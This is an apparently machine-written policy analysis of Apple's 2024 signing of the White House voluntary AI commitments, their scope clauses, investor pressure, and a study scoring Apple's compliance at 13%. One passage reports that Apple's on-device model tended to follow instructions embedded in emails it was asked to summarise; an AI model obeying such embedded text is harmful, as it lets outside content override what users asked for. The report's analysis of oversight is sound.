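# Apple and the White House Voluntary AI Commitments: The July 2024 Pledge and Apple's Later Conduct

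## What Apple signed in July 2024

On 26 July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had signed the voluntary AI commitments, eight pledges on the safety, security and trustworthiness of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request). Apple was the sixteenth signatory, joining companies that had made the pledges to President Biden's administration the year before. A company that breaks them faces no penalty. The White House mentioned Apple's signature in one sentence of a long fact sheet. Almost all of the rest described what federal agencies had done in the nine months since Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

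Companies signed the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as having a responsibility to make their products safe. In September 2023 the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone in July 2024. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called the signing "a natural outgrowth" of Apple's product launch that June, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI commitments* (2024).

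The product was Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac that rewrite text, summarise notifications and make pictures. It runs on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In June, Apple (2024) described two of them, a small language model that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests the device can't handle. Apple designed the system to keep users' data private.

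### The eight commitments

Two versions of the text exist. The July 2023 signatories accepted the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and the September 2023 signatories accepted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The eight pledges are nearly the same in both. In plain words, a signatory promises to:

1. Red-team its models, that is, test them by deliberately trying to make them misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Staff and independent experts both do the testing. They look for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking skills, risks from connecting the model to other tools, the ability to self-replicate, and bias. The company also promises to advance safety research and to disclose its red-teaming and safety procedures.
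2. Work towards sharing information with governments and other companies about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and join or set up a forum for common safety standards.
3. Guard its unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so the company limits access to staff who need it, stores the weights securely and runs a programme to detect insider threats.
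4. Reward outsiders who find flaws, through prizes or contests, or by extending an existing bug bounty (a standing offer to pay people who report flaws) to its AI systems.
5. Help people recognise AI-made sound and pictures, through provenance data (a record of origin attached to the content), watermarks (marks hidden in it), or both. The company also promises a tool for checking whether its own system made a given item, and cooperation on industry standards.
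6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities and limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, the safety evaluations, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
7. Give priority to research on the harms AI can do to society, empower its trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children.
8. Support AI work on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

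Anyone checking on a signatory needs to know which commitments it must carry out in public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored Apple lowest of the sixteen companies at 13%, states that companies promised publication only under the sixth commitment, on model reports. This slightly understates what they promised. The red-teaming commitment ends with a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in those same reports, and the White House included publishing the results of safety assessments among a company's duties in its preamble to the July text.

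Bug bounties and watermark checkers are also of little use unless people know about them, although no company pledged to report on them. A company could keep most of the other pledges privately, for example by running an excellent insider-threat programme or warning only the government about a dangerous capability. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its pledge on insider threats, but much stronger evidence that it broke its pledge on red-teaming, provided that the pledges cover the model in question.

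### Which models the pledges cover

That proviso is a large one. Both versions contain a scope clause that limits the pledges to certain models "where commitments mention particular models", but the two clauses differ considerably.

In July 2023 the White House limited the pledges to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", citing GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a system no more capable than GPT-4 fell outside the pledges. By September 2023 the threshold had become "the current most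 advanced model produced by the company" making the pledge, so a firm well behind the leaders could come within scope by surpassing its own best model.

The clause affects the commitments on outside red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and model reports, because each refers to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The commitments on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges contain no such phrase, so they apply to Apple whatever its models can do.

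Apple's 2024 language models almost certainly fell outside the July clause, because they were not "overall more powerful" than GPT-4. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's technical report from that summer, describes a test in which human graders compared answers to 1,393 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Against GPT-4, Apple's server model won 29.3% of the comparisons, tied 31.9% and lost 38.8%. It beat GPT-4 on one test of following instructions (88.5 to 85.4) and on average accuracy in using software tools (89.5 to 86.2), but on Arena Hard, another automated benchmark, it scored 35.5 to GPT-4's 78.0. Apple tested against a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which was newer than the one the White House had in mind in July 2023. But if "current" in the clause means current at the time of each release, the standard was higher by 2024 too.

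Apple's 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, gives its new server model a score of 80.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 2024 model scored 75.4, but the test set-ups differed, so the gain is approximate. Apple acknowledged that the new model still trailed GPT-4o by a clear margin. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an outside study that tested the server model, also found it well behind leading competitors. If the threshold for the scope-limited pledges moves with the industry frontier, Apple has probably never released a language model that they cover.

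The September clause is harder to apply because it depends on the words "current" and "produced". Apple had presented its server model in June 2024, the month before it signed. If that model already counted as Apple's most advanced, the duties would begin with the first more powerful model, which on Apple's figures means the 2025 server model. (Apple's engineers also mention training "larger models" on the same infrastructure. If one of those was stronger, a later model would have to exceed it to be covered.) But Apple Intelligence only reached the public in October 2024, as *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (Crouse, 2024) had reported it would. If the comparison is with the last model Apple had released to customers, the October release would be covered. The word "produced" favours the narrower reading, while the pledges' stated purpose of making products safe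 before the public gets them favours the broader one. On the narrower reading, the small on-device model is not covered, because it was weaker than the server model.

The July clause used DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released in 2022, as the benchmark for image generators. Apple's image generator, a new model in 2024, might well have exceeded that benchmark if it still applied. The September clause has no separate benchmark for images, so readers must decide whether an image generator is "overall more powerful" than a language model. Apple's 2024 report describes only the two language models in detail, so it does not settle the question.

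The White House did not say which version Apple signed. Its fact sheet referred to the commitments received from "15 leading U.S. AI companies last year", a number that includes both earlier rounds. Press accounts differ. Crouse dated the commitments to September 2023, but she also wrote that the White House first announced them then, which is wrong by two months, so her date is weak evidence. GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden's pledge* connected Apple's signature with the July 2023 announcement and did not mention a second text. Wang and colleagues quote both clauses without assigning Apple to either. No source found settles the question. The September version is the better guess because it was more recent and a company joining in 2024 would ordinarily get the latest wording.

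The choice between the July and September 2023 texts affects both which models are covered and how strict the duties are. The September text added several qualifications. Companies had to give attention to the listed red-teaming risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new passage in the preamble recognised that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role. Apple could reasonably argue from this that a model for tidying up emails needs less testing for weapons knowledge than a general chatbot does. The July text has no basis for this argument, but Apple would have little need for it because that text doesn't cover its language models.

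### The exemption for obvious AI content

The watermarking commitment has the same limit in both versions. It excludes sound and pictures that are "readily distinguishable from reality", and content that a company designs to be easily recognisable as the product of its AI. The White House gave the default voices of AI assistants as an example. People who ask Siri, Apple's assistant, a question already know that a machine is answering, so the audio doesn't need a hidden mark to tell them.

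For Apple, the exemption could cover much more than Siri. Apple described its image model as a way to make "playful images" to send to family and friends. A cartoon of a friend in a party hat is readily distinguishable from reality, so Apple would not have to watermark it, but the exemption would not cover a realistic picture of the same friend. The White House named no one to judge the cases in between, so each company decides for itself. It also set no deadline for developing a watermark. The marking duty applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, so a slow developer can keep releasing unmarked systems in the meantime.

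The watermarking pledge does not cover text. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, called this a missed opportunity, given that the most powerful systems of 2023 mostly produced text. The pledge therefore never applied to the writing and summarising features at the centre of Apple Intelligence.

### No monitor, no penalty, no end date

Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor whether Apple and the other signatories kept their commitments, or to tell the public what they had done. When the first seven companies signed, the Associated Press (2023) reported that some pledges called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. As follow-up, the administration said it would "remind these companies of their responsibilities".

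The pledges have no fixed end date. The companies "intend" them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify whose regulations would count or how many of the issues they would have to cover. The next administration rescinded the executive order but left the pledges in place.

In July 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. In September it called them a "bridge to government action". When Apple signed, Buchanan told Tech Brew that the signature showed the commitments had become "the cornerstone of responsible AI innovation", but he also said that Congress would need to act. Several people told the newsletter Transformer, for its one-year review *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the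 White House*, that starting with voluntary pledges is practical because companies can adopt them much faster than Congress can pass a law, and policymakers get to see prototypes of possible rules at work.

Many critics accepted the commitments as a first step but doubted that a second would follow. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the pledges valuable but said they must lead to binding regulation, and his colleague Fist wanted a way for companies to prove they had kept their promises. A year later, the University of Michigan School of Information, introducing the views of its lecturer Merve Hickok, described the commitments as a good first step that remained "voluntary and unenforceable". James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told reporters in 2023 that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

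The loose wording may be as serious a weakness as the lack of a penalty. A company can keep to the text while doing very little, and even a regulator with real powers would have run into that difficulty. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. As an example, he cited the bug bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, which technically satisfied the pledge but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to make a model ignore its safeguards.

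## Why Apple signed a year after the first companies

Apple does not seem to have publicly explained why it signed in July 2024 rather than 2023. The only official explanation found is Ben Buchanan's remark to Tech Brew that the signature was "a natural outgrowth" of the June product launch. Buchanan spoke for the administration and immediately went on to present the signature as a success for the commitments, so he had some reason to make it sound expected.

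The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), gives no reason for the timing. Reporters did not find one either. AFP's *Apple agrees to abide by White House AI safeguards* (2024) and FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* contain no comment from Apple, and Ayyub and Shakil's Reuters report, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, attributes the news only to the White House.

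The only statement found from Apple itself came about six months later, in the proxy statement for its 2025 annual meeting (the document a company sends its shareholders before they vote). Apple (2025) called itself a "signatory to the White House Voluntary AI Commitments" and said it had agreed to prioritise research on AI's risks to society, including risks to privacy. Apple did not say why it had signed when it did.

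Buchanan's account fits the dates better than the alternatives do. It explains why Apple signed in the summer of 2024, but it does much less to explain why Apple did not sign in 2023, when the White House accepted companies that hardly developed models.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | The first seven companies sign |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies sign; on the same day, union-linked funds ask Apple for a report on its use of AI |
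| 28 February 2024 | Apple's shareholders vote the request down |
| June 2024 | Apple announces Apple Intelligence |
| 26 July 2024 | The White House announces Apple's signature |
| The following week | Apple gives developers a first test version and publishes its technical report |
| October 2024 | Apple releases the first features to the public |

Tom's Guide's *Apple signs AI safety pact alongside OpenAI and Meta* wrongly places the signature after the first beta, or test version, of Apple Intelligence. Wang and colleagues write that Apple committed "following the launch" of Apple Intelligence, which is true only if "launch" means the June presentation. MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Follow President Biden's AI Safety Guidelines* noted that Apple Intelligence was not yet available even in beta, and three days after the signing Crouse still said the developers' version was due that week.

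Apple signed about three months before the October release, which matters because the White House wanted companies to make their products safe before the public got them. Whatever the scope clauses let Apple leave out, it had time to test the features with the pledges in mind.

The exact day probably reveals little about Apple. The White House announced Apple's signature on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden's executive order on AI, and said the same day that federal agencies had finished all the work due by then. Apple may have agreed earlier and let the administration choose when to announce it. This is an inference, but it is a reason not to read much into the three days between the signature and the first beta.

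### No generative product in 2023

Apple may have waited because it had nothing for the pledges to cover. The timing fits this explanation, since Apple signed within two months of announcing Apple Intelligence. The content of the pledges fits too, because a company without a generative model has little to red-team, watermark or report on.

In October 2023, Apple's lawyers wrote that AI and machine learning were integral to "virtually every one of its products", and listed Siri, Fall Detection, Crash Detection and the heart-monitoring feature ECG, among others. Hardly any of this was generative AI of the kind the White House had in mind. Personal Voice, which creates a synthetic version of the user's voice, came closest.

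Other companies signed without a product, so Apple could have signed in 2023, though it had less reason to without one. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving the same commitments to companies in very different businesses, including some that largely do not develop models. Three of the eight pledges apply whether or not a company has a model within scope. In February 2024, four months before it had a generative product to show, Apple joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-convened group of more than 200 organisations working on AI safety standards.

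### Whether the White House asked

Apple may also have been absent in 2023 because nobody invited it. The administration sought companies out. FedScoop describes Vice President Kamala Harris as a leader in obtaining the commitments. The commerce secretary and the president's chief of staff convened the second group in person, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Both times the White House spoke of "leading" companies or industry "leaders". Apple had no chatbot or image generator on the market, so officials could reasonably have left it out. Even in July 2024, AFP described Apple as trying to reassure users that it was not falling behind in AI.

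The second round makes this less likely. By September 2023 the White House had included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, none of which was competing to build the most powerful models. Officials who included those companies very likely considered Apple too, although they may have decided to wait. None of the sources found names the companies that officials approached or reports that Apple turned them down, so an outsider can't tell whether Apple declined or was never asked.

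### Pressure from shareholders

The request of 12 September 2023 came from the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which are linked to the largest federation of American trade unions. The funds wanted Apple to publish a report on its use of AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. They cited concerns about biased hiring decisions, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and political deepfakes.

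Apple asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let it keep the proposal off the ballot. Its lawyers argued that the proposal concerned ordinary business and would let shareholders micromanage the company. In November the funds' adviser replied that fifteen companies, "but not the Company", had endorsed the White House commitments, and sent a copy to Apple's lawyer. Investors were therefore using Apple's absence from the list against it eight months before it signed. On 3 January 2024 the SEC (2024) refused Apple's request, finding that the proposal went beyond ordinary business. Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO said that Apple and Disney, which had received a similar proposal, "haven't even begun to grapple with these ethical issues", according to Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI*.

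The board then urged shareholders to vote no. In Apple's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), it argued that the company's existing policies already dealt with discrimination, bias and privacy. It also argued that the requested report was far too broad, because it would cover nearly every product Apple sold and could reveal confidential research to competitors. It called the request premature because regulators around the world were still writing their rules.

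The proposal failed at the meeting on 28 February, with 37.5% of the votes cast for or against it in favour. Apple (2024) reported 3,333,209,334 votes for, 5,549,219,868 against and 251,058,705 abstentions. Counting the abstentions lowers the share to 36.5%, which is probably why Manifest, a shareholder-voting specialist, gives "more than 36%". The Daily Maverick reported that the proposal came closer to passing than any other shareholder proposal that day.

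The proposal's supporters included two of Apple's ten largest shareholders, Norges Bank Investment Management and Legal & General, according to ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar told the publication that Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway, which together held about a fifth of the stock, had probably not backed the proposal, and that close to a majority of the other shareholders might have. His estimate may have been low. If those three voted all the shares listed for them in Apple's proxy statement against the proposal, well over half of the remaining votes were in favour.

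Some of these investors had the White House pledges in mind. One of the asset manager Candriam's stated reasons for voting yes was that some of Apple's peers had committed to reducing AI risks, according to PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, an entry in a database of shareholder votes. The British investment manager Rathbones also supported the proposal, and its account of the vote, *Apple*, opens with the July 2023 commitments.

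Apple took several steps after the vote that may have been responses to this pressure. Rathbones reported that the chief executive, Tim Cook, promised at the meeting to disclose more about the company's plans for generative AI later in the year. In June 2024 Apple published four principles for responsible AI: to give users useful tools, to represent them without stereotypes, to design with care against misuse, and to protect privacy. The funds had asked to see ethical guidelines of roughly this kind. Apple signed the White House commitments in July. In January 2025, when shareholders proposed another report, on data privacy in AI, Apple cited both the principles and the signature in arguing that the report was unnecessary.

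Apple therefore found the signature useful in dealing with its investors, who probably gave it one more reason to sign, but nothing found shows that they were the deciding reason. Apple signed five months after the vote but less than two months after Cook presented its generative AI in June. He would presumably have done so however the vote had gone, and a company presenting such a product would want some principles to go with it. The funds had also asked for a report on how Apple used AI across its business, which the White House pledges don't require.

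### Reluctance to disclose

The dispute over the proposal is also the best evidence that Apple was reluctant to open its AI work to outsiders. Its lawyers listed areas that a report might have to cover, such as supply chains and building security, but warned in a footnote that the list should not be taken to mean Apple used AI in any of them. SEC rules let a company leave out a proposal that it has already substantially carried out, but Apple did not claim to have done so, as the funds' adviser pointed out. If Apple thought a report on AI premature in January 2024, it may well have felt the same in July 2023 about a pledge to publish reports on its models. This is an inference, because Apple never said so about the White House pledges.

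Apple also stayed out of most other AI agreements, but this does not show that it was reluctant to sign. It was not among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which asked developers to publish plans for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. At the end of 2024 it also did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, whose members Wang and colleagues list as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Both were meant for companies at the frontier of AI, and Apple was not one of them.

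The EU AI Pact of September 2024 is a better test. Signatories promised to follow parts of the EU's AI Act before the law required them to, and they did not need an advanced model to take part. More than 100 companies joined. DigiTimes lists Booking.com, Mastercard and Samsung among them, alongside Google and Microsoft. *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that Apple did not sign. Apple had by then announced Apple Intelligence and signed the White House commitments, so the lack of a generative product can't explain this absence.

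Accounts differ on why Apple declined to join the EU's AI Pact. The European Audiovisual Observatory attributes the decision to scepticism about the EU's new AI laws, which it says Apple shared with Meta and X. Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, citing Politico, reports that Apple said it was working directly with the EU authorities. Refusing the pact did not necessarily mean a company was wary of safety pledges. Anthropic, which had signed the White House commitments in the first round and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, was also missing from the list just before the launch, according to DigiTimes.

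Apple did join the safety institute's consortium and sign the White House commitments, but neither required much of it. The consortium was a forum for working on standards. The White House pledges had no monitor and no penalty, and their scope clauses probably left out most of what Apple was building. A company that disliked disclosure could accept both without changing its habits. But the pledges would have required just as little of Apple in 2023. Reluctance can explain why Apple was slow to sign, but not why it signed in July 2024. The most visible change in Apple's position by then was the one Buchanan named, that it now had a generative AI product to sell.

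## How researchers scored Apple at 13 percent

The 13% figure comes from a study that Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford published in October 2025. They looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had kept each part of its pledges. Apple earned 4 of 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 (83.3%), and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI, the companies just above Apple, earned 11 each (36.7%).

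The individual scores add up to 256 of a possible 480 points, an average of 53.3%. The abstract in the conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives the average as 54%, while the abstract on the proceedings web page gives 52%.

### From eight pledges to thirty questions

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. The seventh commitment, for instance, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company gets one point or zero for each indicator. All indicators count equally, so the commitment on model reports, with seven indicators, affects the total much more than the one on bounties, with two.

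The White House never defined how much a company had to do to meet each commitment, so the researchers wrote their own criteria and refined them as disagreements came up during scoring. To earn the point for trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Apple mentioned a Responsible AI team but published nothing on the team's powers, so it got no point.

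Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, which excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They first collected the main documents by hand, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the pages it found. They acknowledge that they may have missed some documents, because companies withdraw pages or bury them deep in their websites.

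Two authors then separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the rest until they settled on a score. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but the figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, which is more than Apple's total score of four.

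When an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers judged the company's flagship, its most prominent or capable one. For Apple, they scored the language models behind Apple Intelligence without asking whether either scope clause covered them. Apple could therefore lose points for not doing things it had arguably never promised to do.

### Five months instead of fifteen

Apple had 158 days between the announcement of its signature and the cut-off, while every other company had at least fifteen months. Wang and colleagues mention this in a footnote but did not adjust for it.

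The short interval matters most for the main piece of evidence, Apple's 2024 technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, which Wang and colleagues cited for seven of Apple's thirty scores. Apple's researchers submitted it on 29 July 2024, three days after the White House announced the signature, so they had presumably written most of it before Apple publicly took on the pledges.

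More time might not have raised Apple's score much. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September 2023 signatories 44.6%, although they signed less than two months apart. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fit the pledges better. Five months was also enough time for Apple to publish a page of prohibited uses.

### Where the four points came from

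| Commitment | Apple's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| Bounties for outsiders | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 0 of 4 | 92% |
| Model reports | 1 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |

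Apple earned two of its points for joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and reporting what its models can do, as all sixteen companies had done. It earned the other two for publishing AI safety research, including a paper on making language models less toxic, and for its privacy work, including Private Cloud Compute.

In 14 of the 26 cases where they refused Apple credit, Wang and colleagues found nothing relevant. In the other 12, they found something related but judged it insufficient. For example, Apple's developer academy taught AI, but not to workers or the public in general.

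Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, which Apple had not joined, earned two points for membership alone. The researchers accepted membership as evidence both of sharing information with other companies and of belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The forum's six members were also the six highest scorers, though the two points account for only a small part of their lead over Apple.

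Apple was the only signatory to get no point for reporting inappropriate uses of its models. OpenAI, Adobe and Scale AI all earned this easy point with ordinary usage policies. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* comes closest with its safety taxonomy, a list of harmful content with 12 categories and 51 subcategories. Apple used the taxonomy to test and filter its models' output, not to tell customers what they should not use the models for.

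### Red-teaming without national security

Apple did describe its red-teaming in the technical report. Each human tester receives a category from the taxonomy and a method of attack, such as a jailbreak or a persuasive argument, and tries to get a harmful answer from the model. Apple also used automated attacks.

Wang and colleagues gave Apple no point for internal red-teaming, saying that Apple did not mention which risk areas the tests covered. That isn't quite right, since the testers worked from the taxonomy and Apple named several of its entries, including hate speech, discrimination, illegal activities and graphic violence. The researchers were still right to withhold the point, because their criterion also required tests for national security concerns, such as help with biological weapons, and nothing Apple named clearly covers those.

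For external red-teaming, the researchers wanted a description of an organised exercise by independent experts. Apple wrote only that it used "internal and external crowds", which does not make clear whether the people involved were experts.

The researchers were more generous to some other companies. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the external point by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge of 2023. Amazon earned the internal point because its staff manually red-team its systems, and the stated reason for the score does not mention national security. But the researchers denied Adobe and Salesforce the internal point on much the same grounds as Apple.

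### A bounty for the servers

In 2024 Apple extended its existing bug bounty to Private Cloud Compute. Wang and colleagues gave Apple no credit for this because they judged that the bounty covered the computing system and not the AI systems running on it. That is a reasonable reading, since the pledge was meant to uncover weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", and breaking into Apple's servers reveals a different kind of flaw than getting the model to write something dangerous.

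Still, Apple's larger language model runs on those servers, and a company could meet the criterion by covering "additional components" of its flagship. OpenAI received both bounty points, although Transformer's 2024 review had reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have widened the programme before the cut-off, but if the review was still accurate in December, the scores overstate the difference between the two companies' programmes.

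The rubric is also stricter than the pledge on bounties. The pledge required a company either to create a new bounty or to extend an existing one, but Wang and colleagues gave one point for each, so a company that did exactly what it had promised could score 50%.

### Watermarks and the flagship rule

The watermarking scores are the easiest to dispute. Fourteen of the sixteen companies received all four points, many of them, including Cohere and IBM, by default because their flagship models do not produce audio or images. Apple's listed flagship does not either, but Apple received no points.

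Apple's technical report mentions a separate model for making pictures in apps such as Messages, a diffusion model, which is a common type of image generator. Apple had said it would label AI-made images in their metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so. They call Apple the "sole outlier", the only company with audio and visual models to score zero.

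Looking beyond the flagship makes sense, because otherwise a company could avoid the watermarking questions if its best-known product were a language model. The written criterion also refers to any of a company's publicly available models. The researchers looked beyond Microsoft's flagship, the language model Phi-4, and gave the company credit for marking images and synthetic speech made by other systems. But they did not do the same for Amazon, which got the audio point because its flagship, Nova, has no audio capabilities, even though Amazon also makes the voice assistant Alexa.

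Wang and colleagues also made no allowance for an exemption in the fifth commitment, which excludes content that is easy to tell from reality. Apple announced its image generator in June 2024 with three styles: animation, illustration and sketch. None of them imitates a photograph, so Apple has a good argument that it did not have to watermark those pictures, and a fair one that it did not have to provide a tool for detecting them.

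The exemption doesn't apply to the fourth point, which was for working with industry on a common standard. According to Wang and colleagues, six of the eight companies with audio or visual models sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the main industry body in this area. Apple had no affiliation with the coalition. Stability AI didn't either, but it earned the point by working with a related initiative and adopting the coalition's standard.

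The scoring for the security of model weights has a similar default. Palantir received all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it was not a frontier developer. Apple was not one either, but it trained its own models and so had weights to protect, which makes it reasonable to expect something from Apple on this pledge.

### Three doubtful calls on the model report

Apple's score on model reports deserves the closest look because this commitment is a promise to publish. Apple received 1 of 7 points, but the researchers' decision to withhold at least three of the others is hard to reconcile with what Apple published in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*.

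Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Apple had reported appropriate uses. Yet Apple wrote in the introduction that it had tuned the models for writing and refining text, prioritising and summarising notifications, and taking actions within apps. Palantir earned the same point for describing the many uses of its platform.

They also wrote that Apple had described its red-teaming methods but not the results. Apple published no results from the red-teaming exercises themselves, but it did publish results for a set of more than a thousand adversarial prompts, designed partly from what red-teaming had found. Human graders found that the server model broke Apple's safety policy on 6.3% of the prompts and the on-device model on 7.5%, while the rates for competing models ranged from 13.6% to 51.3%. The comparison favors Apple because it wrote the policy and trained its models to follow it,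 but the indicator was about whether a company reports such results, which Apple did.

On limitations, the researchers credited Apple only with a general remark about the weaknesses of using language models as graders. They overlooked Apple's more specific admission that its on-device model tended to follow instructions in text it was supposed to summarise, so it might answer a question in an email instead of summarising the email. Apple presented this as a problem it had worked to reduce, which weakens the case for giving it the point, but Cohere got its point for listing the languages its model supports.

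Apple did not get the point for safety evaluations because the criterion required them to address severe risks, such as chemical and biological weapons or child safety. Apple's results covered harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy. The only reason stated for the score was that Apple "reports safety evaluations". Microsoft and IBM lost the point for similar reasons.

### How far the score could move

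The calculation below adds the disputed points to Apple's total step by step and leaves every other company's score unchanged. It is not from Wang and colleagues.

| Points added | Apple's total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 4 of 30 | 13.3% |
| All four for watermarking, as for Cohere and IBM | 8 of 30 | 26.7% |
| Internal and external red-teaming | 10 of 30 | 33.3% |
| One for the Private Cloud Compute bounty | 11 of 30 | 36.7% |
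| Three for the model report | 14 of 30 | 46.7% |

A score of 36.7% would tie Apple with Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI, but looser rules would help some of them too. Adobe red-teamed its image generator without naming the risk areas, and Stability AI described red-teaming without separating internal from external work, so both would probably gain points. Deciding every one of these disputes in Apple's favour would raise its score to 46.7%, still below the sixteen companies' average under the stricter rules.

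Other ways of counting leave Apple in last place. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers its score to 11%, with Stability AI next lowest at 30%. Removing the watermarking questions for everyone, so that no company gains from having nothing to watermark, gives Apple 4 of 26 points (15.4%) and roughly halves the gap to the next lowest companies, Adobe and Inflection, which get 7 (26.9%). Apple's low rank is therefore much more certain than its 13% score, which could easily have been twice as high if the researchers had made a few different choices.

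### Why score only what companies publish

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept its pledges without publishing proof, and that it may have good reasons not to publish. Details of how it protects its weights could help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. The researchers argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made these commitments in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. Scoring disclosure also leaves each company in control of its own score. The researchers also argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits, and point out that at least one company earned a point on nearly every indicator, including all three on model weights.

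Even so, Apple's zero for insider-threat detection reveals almost nothing about how well it guards its models.

Journalists who reviewed the earlier signatories in 2024 found the same lack of information. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise her as finding good evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less of information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed thorough red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results". Neither publication's review covered Apple. Heikkilä's appeared on the first anniversary of the July 2023 pledges, a few days before the White House announced that Apple had signed.

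Wang and colleagues include no reply from Apple to its score. They list eight signatories that had published or otherwise discussed how they were carrying out the commitments, and Apple is not among them. The eight are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues disagree with some of these companies' accounts but hold up Anthropic's web page, which matches each promise to the steps taken, as an example for the others.

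## What Apple has done since the scoring ended

Wang and colleagues collected no evidence after 31 December 2024. In the two years since, Apple has released two new generations of foundation models, the second built with Google, and has started adding hidden watermarks to AI-generated images. Some of this would probably earn points under the researchers' criteria. But Apple has disclosed less about its safety testing with each generation.

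### The models Apple built with Google

On 8 June 2026 Apple (2026) announced a new Apple Intelligence, with models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Two of the five new models run on the device and three run on Private Cloud Compute. One of the server models makes and edits images. The most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, where Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute.

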